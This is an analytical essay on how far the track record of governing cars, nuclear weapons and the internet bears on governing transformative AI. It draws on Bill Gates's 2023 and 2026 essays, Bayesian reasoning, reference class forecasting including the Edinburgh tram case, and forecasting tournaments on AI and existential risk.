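# How Much Past Governance Success Should Count as Evidence About Governing Transformative AI

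## The argument that we have managed dangerous technologies before

In debates about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), optimists often point out that governments, companies and international bodies brought cars, aircraft and nuclear weapons under some kind of control, and conclude that they can probably do the same with AI. Critics answer that those efforts went less well than optimists suggest, or that AI differs too much from earlier technologies for the history to count. The dispute is hardest to settle for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody has yet governed such a technology from start to finish, so any estimate of the chances has to rely on evidence from other cases.

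### Gates in 2023 and in 2026

In *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, published in July 2023, the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argued that the best reason to think people can manage those risks is that "we have done it before". His main example was the car. After the first crashes, societies kept their cars and adopted speed limits, safety standards, licences and drunk-driving laws. He also cited personal computers and the internet, noting that lawmakers had to adapt fraud laws to the online world. He credited the nuclear non-proliferation regime, the treaties and inspections that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, with preventing all-out nuclear war. He suggested that governments consider a global body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

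The essay is narrower than its closing line suggests. Gates limited it to risks that were already present or soon would be: deepfakes, cyberattacks, lost jobs, biased or invented answers, and students who let AI do their writing. He explicitly excluded AI "that can learn any subject or task". He also expected AI to affect work as much as the personal computer did, but less than the Industrial Revolution. Most of the essay therefore concerns something less than transformative AI, and quoting "we have done it before" as a reason for calm about transformative AI extends the claim beyond the risks he was mainly discussing.

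Gates took a very different tone three years later in *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (August 2026), where he asked for a plan to make sure that the good outweighs the bad. He wrote that "right now we are not preparing for" the work of making AI a force for good, and that today's institutions were not designed for a technology that spreads so fast and touches so much of life. He also criticized a kind of comparison he had once relied on, writing that "analogies to the effects of past innovations are misleading".

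Gates argued that the personal computer took twenty years to change working life much because developers had to write the software, prices had to fall and people had to learn the tools. AI, in his account, runs on devices that people already own and takes instructions in ordinary language. He also argued that the American move from farm work to office work took several generations and created jobs that required human thinking, whereas AI can do the thinking itself.

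Gates's strongest wording comes from an interview with The New York Times the week before the essay appeared. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), which carried the interview, he called the AI era "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different". He was talking about employment. Past breakthroughs had created more jobs than they eliminated, he said, and he could not believe that people in the industry expected the same again. The phrase does not appear in the August essay. The essay also does not mention its 2023 predecessor or take back the claim that institutions controlled cars and nuclear weapons, so it would be wrong to call it a retraction.

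Some of Gates's judgements did change, though. He once expected AI to bring a change on the scale of the personal computer, and now expects one of the most turbulent periods in human history. He told GeekWire that he used to see loss of control over AI as a problem for "many years from now" and is no longer convinced of that. He is also more open to slowing down. In 2023 he opposed a temporary halt, arguing that criminals would carry on regardless, and in an ABC News interview that year, recalled in Good Morning America's coverage of the new essay, he warned against pausing only "the good guys". In 2026 he wrote that he would likely support a credible plan to slow AI down globally, but that he did not expect to see one. This shift is smaller than it first appears, because he had objected to a halt that only careful developers would observe, and the plan he would likely support would bind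 everyone.

Gates has also continued to draw on history. The new international organisation he proposed in August would borrow from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, published in December 2026, he called the analogy with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading". Yet *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) reports that the same letter defends the claim that only the federal government can respond at the necessary scale by citing the jobs the government created in the Great Depression, the G.I. Bill that educated veterans after the Second World War, and the trillions of dollars it mobilised during COVID.

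These positions are consistent, but they separate two uses of the past that the 2023 essay did not distinguish. Someone can propose copying the design of the nuclear inspectorate without being at all confident that governments will build the new agency in time. Gates himself says it is fair to ask whether the world's institutions are up to the task. This section weighs the other use, which treats past success as a reason to expect success with AI.

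### The argument in premises, and its mirror image

Stated as a prediction, the optimistic argument runs as follows:

1. Institutions controlled past dangerous technologies.
2. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that matter for control.
3. Therefore, institutions will probably control AI.

The argument is inductive, so even if both premises are true, the conclusion is only likely. How likely it is depends on how strongly we read the premises. Premise 1 is vague about how many past technologies institutions controlled and what counts as control.

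The first gap matters because "probable" is a much stronger claim than "possible". Gates wrote in 2023 that history shows it is possible to solve the problems that new technologies create, and a single good case is enough to prove that. Showing that success is probable requires knowing how often institutions succeeded and how often they did not, and a list of successes leaves out the failures.

The 2023 essay's test for control was that people "come out better off in the end", after a lot of turbulence. A technology can pass that test after killing a great many people, as the car did, so the test gives little reassurance about a technology whose first large failure might leave nobody able to try again. A stricter standard is preferable. Governance means the rules, institutions and agreements through which governments, companies and others steer how people develop and use a technology. A governance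 success is an outcome in which governance kept the technology's harm below a stated level by a stated time. Someone who claims a success has to name the level and the date, and show that governance was the cause. For example, no all-out nuclear war has happened, but the claim that the non-proliferation regime prevented one needs its own argument.

Gates changed his mind about Premise 2, at least for AI's effects on society. It is also the premise that people most often leave unstated. Any two technologies resemble each other in countless ways, most of them irrelevant to the argument. Private firms sell both AI and cars to the public, for example, but this matters only if it helps explain why the rules for cars worked. If they worked because lawmakers had decades to learn from crashes, the relevant question is whether lawmakers will have that long with AI. The main complaint in the August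 essay is that they will not, which directly challenges the premise.

The pessimistic argument has exactly the same form:

1. Institutions failed to control past dangerous technologies in time.
2. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that made control fail.
3. Therefore, institutions will probably fail to control AI.

Gates's own essays also include past changes that were handled badly. In 2023 he asked governments and businesses to manage job losses from AI well, to avoid the kind of disruption that came with the decline of American manufacturing. In 2026 he wrote that people are only beginning to understand the dangers that the internet, and social media in particular, can hold for young people's development, and that we should not wait another generation to take such dangers seriously with AI. The later essay thus uses the internet as a warning, although the earlier one had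 presented it as a case of successful adaptation. Both descriptions may well be right, because whether the internet counts as a success depends on which harm one considers, and when. Lawmakers adapted the law on fraud but were slow to protect children.

The first premises of the two arguments can therefore both be true, as long as neither is a claim about all technologies. Institutions controlled some technologies and failed to control others, so showing only that there were successes, or only that there were failures, does not yet make a case either way. The objection that AI is too different also applies to both arguments. If AI is so unlike cars that the success of road laws is no evidence about governing it, then someone who cites social media as a bad sign must explain why AI is sufficiently like social media.

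If AI is harder to govern than earlier technologies, past failures are stronger evidence about it than past successes. Institutions that could not manage an easier problem will probably not manage a harder one, whereas those that succeeded may still fail. This supports pessimism only if the institutions that failed were trying. Governments sometimes neglect a technology because they see little danger in it, and such neglect is weaker evidence of what they would do when thoroughly alarmed.

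### Terms for arguing from past cases

A track record is the collected outcomes, good and bad, of past attempts to govern technologies. To predict a new case from it, a forecaster picks a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the new one, and calculates the base rate, the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. Suppose a reference class holds 20 technologies and institutions kept harm below a chosen level in 12 of them. The base rate of governance success is then 60%. A different choice of 20 technologies might give 30% or 80%, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

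A forecast takes the outside view when it starts from how similar past cases turned out, and the inside view when it builds on the details of the case at hand. In 2023 Gates relied on the outside view, arguing that people had coped with earlier innovations and could be expected to cope with this one. In 2026 he argued mostly from the inside view. He said that AI spreads over devices people already own, that it can replace human thinking, that the leading countries and companies have strong reasons to go at full speed, and that no plan exists. He therefore told Axios that the current course had "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" (*Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, 2026). Most forecasters combine the two views and have to decide how much weight to give each.

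### How a good record can be weak evidence

A better track record does not always give stronger evidence about AI, and a little probability theory shows why.

Take the claim that institutions will govern transformative AI successfully. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. One form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, uses this ratio as a multiplier:

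new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the claim is true, a probability of 50%. Suppose also that a track record as good as the actual one had a 90% chance of arising if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3. The new odds are 3 to 1, so the probability rises to 75%. A ratio of one third, which a pessimist might propose for a record full of failures, would instead lower the probability from 50% to 25%. A ratio of 1 would leave it unchanged.

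The ratio depends on more than the quality of the record. What happens with AI cannot change the history of car safety, so the record can be evidence about AI only through something the two have in common, most obviously the general competence of institutions. Suppose, in a second set of invented figures, that institutions have a 50% chance of being competent. Competent institutions produce a record this good 90% of the time, and incompetent ones 30% of the time. Seeing the good record should then raise the chance that institutions are competent from 50% to 75%. If competence alone determines whether institutions govern AI successfully, their chance of success also rises to 75%, as before.

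But suppose instead that the outcome depends mostly on something else, such as how quickly the harm arrives once a system goes wrong. Competence still helps a little: competent institutions succeed with AI 55% of the time and incompetent ones 45%. The chance of success after seeing the record is then

0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.525

or 52.5%. The record is just as good as it was in the first version, and it teaches just as much about institutions. It has nevertheless moved the estimate about AI by only two and a half percentage points, because a record like this would look much the same whether or not institutions go on to govern AI well. The likelihood ratio has dropped from 3 to about 1.1.

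The same arithmetic limits the case for pessimism. On these assumptions, a record that falls short of the good one lowers the chance of success from 50% to about 46%, and no number of regulatory disasters can lower it below 45% unless they reveal something besides incompetence. Optimists and pessimists can therefore agree on every fact about cars, reactors and the internet and still disagree about AI, because they disagree about how those cases are connected to AI.

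A hand-picked list of examples is even weaker evidence. There have been so many technologies that an advocate could find four encouraging examples just as easily whether or not we are about to govern AI well, so the likelihood ratio for such a list is close to 1. The same is true of four discouraging examples. Only a record that someone compiled without regard to which conclusion it supported can be much stronger evidence.

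To weigh the record, an analyst first needs to find out how well forecasts from past cases generally perform, choose the comparison cases, and count successes and failures by the same standard. The analyst then needs to correct the count for luck and for cases that were never recorded. The next step is to ask whether the causes of past success are present for AI, whether AI is so different that the record no longer applies, and what attempts to govern AI have shown so far. Finally, the analyst needs to calculate how far the estimate should move and decide what to do if people still dispute it.

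## What forecasting research shows about predicting from past cases

Research on forecasting gives a reason to start from the outside view. People who rely on the inside view alone tend to be overconfident, because most things that could go wrong are individually too unlikely to plan for.

### Kahneman's textbook

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. As Kahneman tells it in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters after meeting every Friday for about a year. He then asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years, and all fell between one and a half and two and a half.

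Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox realised that about 40% of them had never finished. Of those that had finished, he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, Fox said it was a little below average. The team talked for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took another eight years. By then the education ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

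Fox already knew about the other teams when, a few minutes earlier, he gave an estimate as hopeful as everyone else's. The other teams' record was informative because it already included the effects of problems that nobody could have listed in advance. Kahneman mentions divorces, illnesses and crises in coordinating with bureaucracies, which were each improbable, although something of the kind was likely to happen.

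The story is weak evidence that base rates work. Fox was relying on his memory of a few teams, and Kahneman himself calls the forecast's accuracy a fluke that should not count as evidence. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes shows that the inside view is far from it. The forecaster then adjusts the base rate for what is special about the case.

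### Reference class forecasting and the Edinburgh tram

Better evidence comes from construction. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned Kahneman's idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting, which has three steps:

1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Work out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
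3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, found that rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast after adjusting for inflation, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. Rail lines also attracted about half the passengers planners had predicted. Cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years, which is hard to explain if the errors came from poor data or crude models. Honest technical errors should also make projects look worse about as often as better, but most of these errors made them look better. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate misrepresentation, since cities compete for grants and a low estimate helps them win. Forecasts about AI governance can be biased in the same way when they come from a company that wants permission to release a product.

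The procedure corrects a cost estimate by adding a percentage called an uplift. An uplift of 40% would have been enough for half of past rail projects, and 57% for four fifths of them. The British government adopted such uplifts in 2004, and the first recorded use was on Line 2, a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoter expected it to cost about £320 million, including a base cost of £255 million and a 25% allowance for surprises. The engineering firm Ove Arup, reviewing the plan for a committee of the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail uplifts to the base cost instead. It calculated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80% chance. It warned that both figures were probably too low because planning was at such an early stage.

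The city later merged its tram plans and divided the work into phases. In December 2007 the business case put the first phase, from the airport to Newhaven, at £498 million, including a 15% risk allowance that the planners thought had a 90% chance of being enough. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, pointed out that, judging by past rail projects, the allowance would have to be about 70% to give that much confidence. The planners thought their tram was different because they had a risk register, outside reviewers and a contracting strategy that would pass risks to the builders. They expected optimism bias to be close to zero by the time they signed the contracts. In an earlier plan they had classed the tram as standard civil engineering, and their data for that category came from three road schemes.

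The Edinburgh tram line opened in May 2014, almost three years late, and stopped short of its planned route at York Place in the city centre. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations* put its cost at £835.7 million, against a budget of £545 million for the whole route. Applying the rail uplifts to the 2007 base estimate of £449 million would have given a budget of £629 million for a 50% chance of not overspending, £705 million for an 80% chance and £754 million for a 90% chance. The comparison is rough, because the uplifts leave out inflation and the inquiry counted borrowing costs and compensation that budgets usually omit. Still, the outside view would have been much closer than the planners were, although too low.

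The inquiry traced the failure to mismanagement, above all by the council's own company, which had never delivered a major project. Forecasters could get a useful warning from the reference class without foreseeing this mismanagement. A forecaster who knew the company was inexperienced would also have had good reason to expect a worse result than the average for the class.

The construction data clearly show that inside views produce inaccurate forecasts. They are less direct evidence that outside views are accurate, because an uplift is calculated to fit past projects and will fit new ones only if projects keep going wrong in similar ways. Seventy years without improvement suggest that they do. Flyvbjerg also concedes that the method may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and that a suitable class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. He expects it to help most with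 projects that are new to the people running them but use well-known technology, whereas governing transformative AI would be new to the people doing it and involve unfamiliar technology.

### Tetlock's tournaments

Politics is closer to AI governance than tram building is. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed deeply about the course of the cold war, and he began to collect and score forecasts (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 experts and roughly 28,000 predictions about politics and economics, some reaching five or ten years ahead. Crude rules that projected the past forward did at least as well as the experts, whose accuracy fell towards chance at about five years.

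A second project tested whether anyone could do better. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a tournament in which teams competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The tournament posed about 500 questions, most of which took between a month and a year to resolve. Forecasters gave probabilities, updated them as news came in, and received scores once the answers were known.

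The project called forecasters in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites work by Mellers and colleagues showing that they stayed accurate over several years, so their success was not just luck. Tetlock reported that the best forecasters typically started with a base rate and then adjusted it for the details of the case. The project also gave some volunteers a tutorial of about an hour that recommended base rates among other techniques. The trained volunteers were roughly 10% more accurate over the following year. Because the tutorial taught several techniques together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from base rates alone.

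Results from AI forecasters hint that finding a base rate and judging a new situation are separate skills. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. The AI systems first drew level on questions that a program generates from data series, where much of the work is looking up figures and establishing base rates. One later ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often concern novel, one-off events. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate.

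This research does not test the kind of forecast that matters most for transformative AI. A tournament with questions lasting months cannot show who is accurate over decades, and it cannot easily show who is right about rare disasters. For example, one forecaster might give each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance, while another gives each a 0.1% chance. The chance that none happens is 37% under the first forecast and 90% under the second. If none happens, the result favors the second forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Forecasts of events without close precedents are even harder to test, because there may be no comparable questions to score.

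Forecasts about governance also tend to be conditional, such as how much a risk would fall if governments adopted a certain law. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that researchers still need to learn how the success of AI forecasters declines on conditional and other unusual questions. Even a resolved question gives only part of the answer, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the law.

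### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 169 people, some of them superforecasters and some experts, estimated the long-range risks of catastrophes from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other causes. They forecast first alone, then with people from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally with another team's arguments to consider. The organisers rewarded accuracy and explanations that helped others become more accurate. Since nobody could wait until 2100 to score the main questions, the tournament relied partly on persuasion in place of the feedback that forecasters get in an ordinary tournament.

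The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Few people changed their minds, although the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents both groups as worth listening to, the experts for their knowledge of the subject and the superforecasters for their record of short-term accuracy.

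If humanity is still here in 2100, that will be almost no evidence about which group's forecast was better. The superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the AI experts gave it 97%, so the likelihood ratio between the two views would be 1.03.

The institute's smaller follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to look for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Neither side moved far towards the other. The participants expected the answer to one of their best short-term questions to close the gap by only about one percentage point. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm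 humanity in some way, and the worried group gave 40%.

How society will respond was an important part of the dispute. A sceptic can accept that AI will become very powerful and still put the risk low because they expect people to notice the danger and act in time, while someone who expects competition to outrun any response will put it high. An extinction forecast therefore already includes a guess about governance, along with guesses about how fast AI will develop and how dangerous it is without any controls. Citing the tournament's 0.38% figure as independent evidence that institutions will cope, or its 3% figure as evidence that they will not, would be partly circular.

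### How the short-term AI forecasts turned out

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three standard tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

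| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The rest of the results do not support treating the experts as better guides to AI risk. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts' forecasts were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. The experts' expectation of rapid change, which had helped them on AI, made their hydrogen forecasts worse. The institute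 also found no significant link between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

Two simple forecasting rules did better than most of the participants. One predicted that nothing would change, and the other predicted that the current trend would continue. Both are outside views of a sort. They did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so their success is weak evidence that they would work for a rapidly changing technology.

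Forecasts over a shorter period came closer. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compared median forecasts with results on several tests of AI systems. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on the computer-use test OSWorld, where the result was 72.6%, and they were 20 percentage points too low on the cybersecurity test Cybench. Epoch AI judged most of these forecasts good, but the misses it reported were underestimates.

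Longer forecasts went out of date quickly. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the level forecast for the end of 2030, soon after the survey closed.

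For someone weighing the governance record, the direction of these errors matters more than which group forecast more accurately. If AI advances keep arriving sooner than forecasters expect, institutions that rely on those forecasts will have less time than they planned for.

### When past cases are a reliable guide

Past cases predict well when there are many similar ones. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest 20 to 30 projects as a minimum to get started, and British officials based the uplifts that applied to the Edinburgh tram on 46 rail projects. A list of governed technologies can easily be that long, but the technologies differ from one another far more than rail projects do. If the class includes only technologies as transformative as AI, the obvious members are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and two cases are too few to support a percentage. Different classes will probably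 give conflicting answers for AI. In a 2023 interview quoted by the Conversable Economist blog, Kahneman advised forecasters to try several classes and to think harder when the answers conflict.

Quick feedback also helps, because it shows forecasters when a reference class or an adjustment is misleading them. Surveys of AI researchers illustrate the difficulty of forecasting without it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a 2018 publication to 2047 in a 2023 survey. It leaves open whether researchers were learning from progress or repeating an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Some questions about AI governance resolve quickly, such as whether a legislature will pass a bill this session or a regulator will meet a deadline, but it takes decades to learn whether institutions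 will keep harm from transformative AI below a stated level over that time.

A stable process matters most, since a base rate carries over only if the new case comes about in much the same way as the old ones. AI governance only partly meets this condition. Legislatures still have to draft, negotiate and vote, and agencies still have to hire inspectors and win court cases, so past timelines for this work should be a fair guide to future ones. The pace of AI has been much less predictable. If, purely as an illustration, comparable safety laws took a median of six years from first draft to enforcement, six years would be a sensible first estimate for the next AI law. Anyone who expects two should have to explain what will be faster this time, just as the tram planners should have had to justify their 15%. Whether six years is soon enough depends on what AI can do by then, which the base rate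 for laws does not measure.

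## Choosing which past cases to compare AI with

Anyone calculating a base rate has to decide which cases to count. British officials estimating the cost of a tram could use other rail projects without much argument. With AI, people who agree about the history still choose different cases, so they reach different forecasts.

### One event, many classes

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both statistics apply to John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, but the first suggests he should stay away and the second suggests he should go.

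Any event belongs to many classes, an outcome can have a different frequency in each, and the frequencies alone do not determine which class to use. More data about Englishmen in general would make one of Venn's figures more precise but would not help estimate John Smith's chances. Data on Englishmen with consumption would help, but we could then narrow the class by age, doctor and diet until he is the only person left in it.

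Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem of choosing a reference class affects every leading theory of probability, not just frequentism, which defines a probability as how often something happens in a class. If a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, someone has to decide which features of the set-up to include. If it is the support that evidence gives to a claim, someone has to decide which evidence to use. If it is a personal degree of belief, a person can report a number without choosing a class, but the theory gives no guidance if any consistent set of numbers is acceptable. If beliefs have to match known frequencies, the person must again choose which frequencies.

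Hájek proposed treating every probability as relative to a condition, such as being English. John Smith then has no single true probability to discover, but he still has to choose which one to act on. Devanesan made a similar point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023). Another philosopher had recommended that doctors treat a patient's probabilities as degrees of belief, but the doctor still has to decide which objective facts should shape the belief.

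Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argued that statistical tools can reduce the problem for a system that makes a great many individual predictions, but cannot solve it for one individual. Transformative AI is much closer to a single case than to a large set of predictions.

### Five candidate classes for AI

In 2023, Gates relied mainly on the class of regulated consumer technologies, such as cars, drugs and aircraft. A forecaster who uses this class would expect governments to control AI eventually, by trial and error and after people have been hurt. There is less reason to expect them to do it quickly. Miessler (2026), in *An Unemotional Analysis of This AI Regulation Situation*, expects governments to regulate AI as they did weapons, drugs, heavy machinery and chemicals, and observes that those policies took decades or centuries to work out.

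The second class is weapons of mass destruction, which Gates uses when he calls for a body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 also ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it was meant to convey how serious the danger is and made no forecast about governments. Judging by these weapons, one would expect hostile states to agree on some limits but keep many of the weapons, and to come close to disaster along the way.

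The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to compare AI with general-purpose technologies, which spread into most parts of an economy. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* groups AI with electricity, the car and the internet, according to Thompson (2026) in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. A forecaster using this class would expect slow adoption, with time for institutions to adapt. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, uses a similar class in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025). It finds it reassuring that two centuries of major advances did not cause widespread job losses or instability, but concedes that this record would be much less reassuring if AI really were a technology like no other.

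The same class can support a gloomier forecast. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (Manheim, 2026) points to the damage that farming did to early farmers' health and to harsh conditions in the first factories. Both revolutions made later generations richer, so whether the class looks good or bad depends on whether one counts the first few decades or the next two centuries. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects the class altogether. It argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that advanced AI will not necessarily spread slowly and that its progress has no strict speed limit.

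International treaties are a fourth option, and the one that suits proposals for a global agreement. Gates cites the protection of the ozone layer, which suggests that countries can agree to give up something profitable. The Financial Times' *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake* (2026) takes the opposite view, that there is "no hope of global regulation of anything any more", because technology companies still act globally and states do not. If so, a treaty from the 1980s belongs to a different class from one that governments might negotiate now.

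The last class consists of encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a version of this the gorilla problem, because gorillas' survival now depends on human decisions in which they have no say. A forecaster using this class would expect people to lose control of AI that is much more capable than they are, because cases where the less capable species stayed in charge are hard to find. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that utopians and pessimists alike treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). The comparison also omits the large difference that gorillas did not design humans, train them or choose which ones to keep.

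These classes overlap, and the car belongs to two of them. One person can also reasonably use different classes for different questions. For example, a writer whom Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) accepts that the economic evidence so far fits a normal general-purpose technology but thinks that AI's cyber and biological risks do not.

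### Rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach, whose work on probability made the problem well known in the twentieth century, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works well for insurers, who can divide drivers by age and city and still have thousands in each group. For rarer events, a class of sufficiently similar cases has too few members to provide reliable statistics. *Multitudinous outside views* (Manheim, 2020) illustrates this with the question of how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live. The life expectancy of North Korean men is an obvious starting point, but Kim is also the dictator of a small country with nuclear weapons, and he knows that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up a nuclear programme. Nobody else fits that full description.

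Narrowing the class also makes the base rate less certain. Suppose, with invented figures, that institutions succeeded in 12 of 20 cases. If those cases were like random draws, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 36% to 81%. With 3 successes in 5 closer cases, the rate is still 60%, but the interval runs from about 15% to 95%, which rules out very little. Reichenbach's rule gives no way to weigh similarity against sample size, or to choose between classes when neither contains the other, as with Venn's Englishmen and consumptives.

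Kahneman advised comparing several classes. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, went further and suggested combining them, with more weight on the more relevant ones, before adjusting for the details of the case. This avoids relying on one bad class, but the answer then depends on the weights. If three classes have success rates of 70%, 40% and 10%, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a combined estimate of 49%, and reversing the weights gives 31%. There is also no complete list of classes to weight. As a commenter on Manheim's post pointed out, even a question about Tesla's share price could use any subset of all stocks over any period.

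A third rule is to fix the class before looking at the outcomes, as medical researchers do when they register a trial's methods in advance. This prevents the most obvious cheating. The rule is hard to follow strictly for famous technologies, because anyone who might draw up the list already knows how cases such as the ozone layer turned out. An analyst can still write a criterion that someone else could apply, such as "every technology on which this legislature held safety hearings between 1950 and 2000", and then include every case that meets it. The class may still be the wrong one. Manheim notes that the emerging diseases of the previous decade were clearly a poor class for COVID-19 in March 2020. A better class would have contained diseases that spread in a similar way, but finding it required an epidemiological model.

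Muehlhauser thinks an outside view works best when the past cases have a causal structure similar to that of the new one, which is a reason to choose cases by their causes and not by surface likeness. He gives the example of processor speeds, which had risen for decades, so a forecaster who projected the record would have expected them to keep rising. They stalled around 2004 because of power consumption and heat. A commenter suspected that this explanation relied on hindsight, and a researcher later checked the semiconductor industry's published roadmaps. The findings suggest that people can know of a cause that could end a trend without predicting that it will. Engineers had identified the physical obstacles well in advance and dated them accurately, but the researcher found nobody who had predicted that speeds would stall. Roadmaps as late as 2005 still contained speed targets that proved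 far too high.

Choosing cases by their causes also brings back the inside view, because the forecaster first needs a theory of why institutions succeeded, and that theory may itself be in dispute. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to end very badly, argues that when the underlying causes are new, people can only reason about them directly and draw loose, qualitative conclusions. The economist Robin Hanson replies that people invent new theories far too easily, and that it is safer to approach unfamiliar subjects with categories that have proved useful on familiar ones. Muehlhauser calls the resulting stalemate "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps insisting on its own preferred class. Manheim guessed in 2020 that Hanson would put AI among the supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment. AI has since attracted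 enormous investment, so anyone who accepted that class would now need a different one.

The causal rule deserves the most weight of the four, because irrelevant cases tell us little about AI, however many there are. The other three mainly limit the analyst's freedom to choose a convenient theory. Testing whether the causes match is a separate step that comes after the counting.

### Kokotajlo's case against the term “outside view”

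In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recommended dropping the term "outside view" altogether. He argued that it originally meant little more than reference class forecasting, but that people in the effective altruism community, where AI risk is a common concern, had stretched it to cover many other practices. They used it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class.

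He complained partly that listeners cannot tell which method a speaker has used. He worried more that the good reputation of reference class forecasting was passing to methods nobody had tested in the same way. The construction data and forecasting tournaments provide little evidence about whether weird-sounding claims are false. He also objected to producing one “outside” number and one “inside” number and mixing them by intuition, which he did not think Tetlock recommended. He wanted people to name the method instead, for example by saying “I'm deferring to the markets” or “this is an analogy”.

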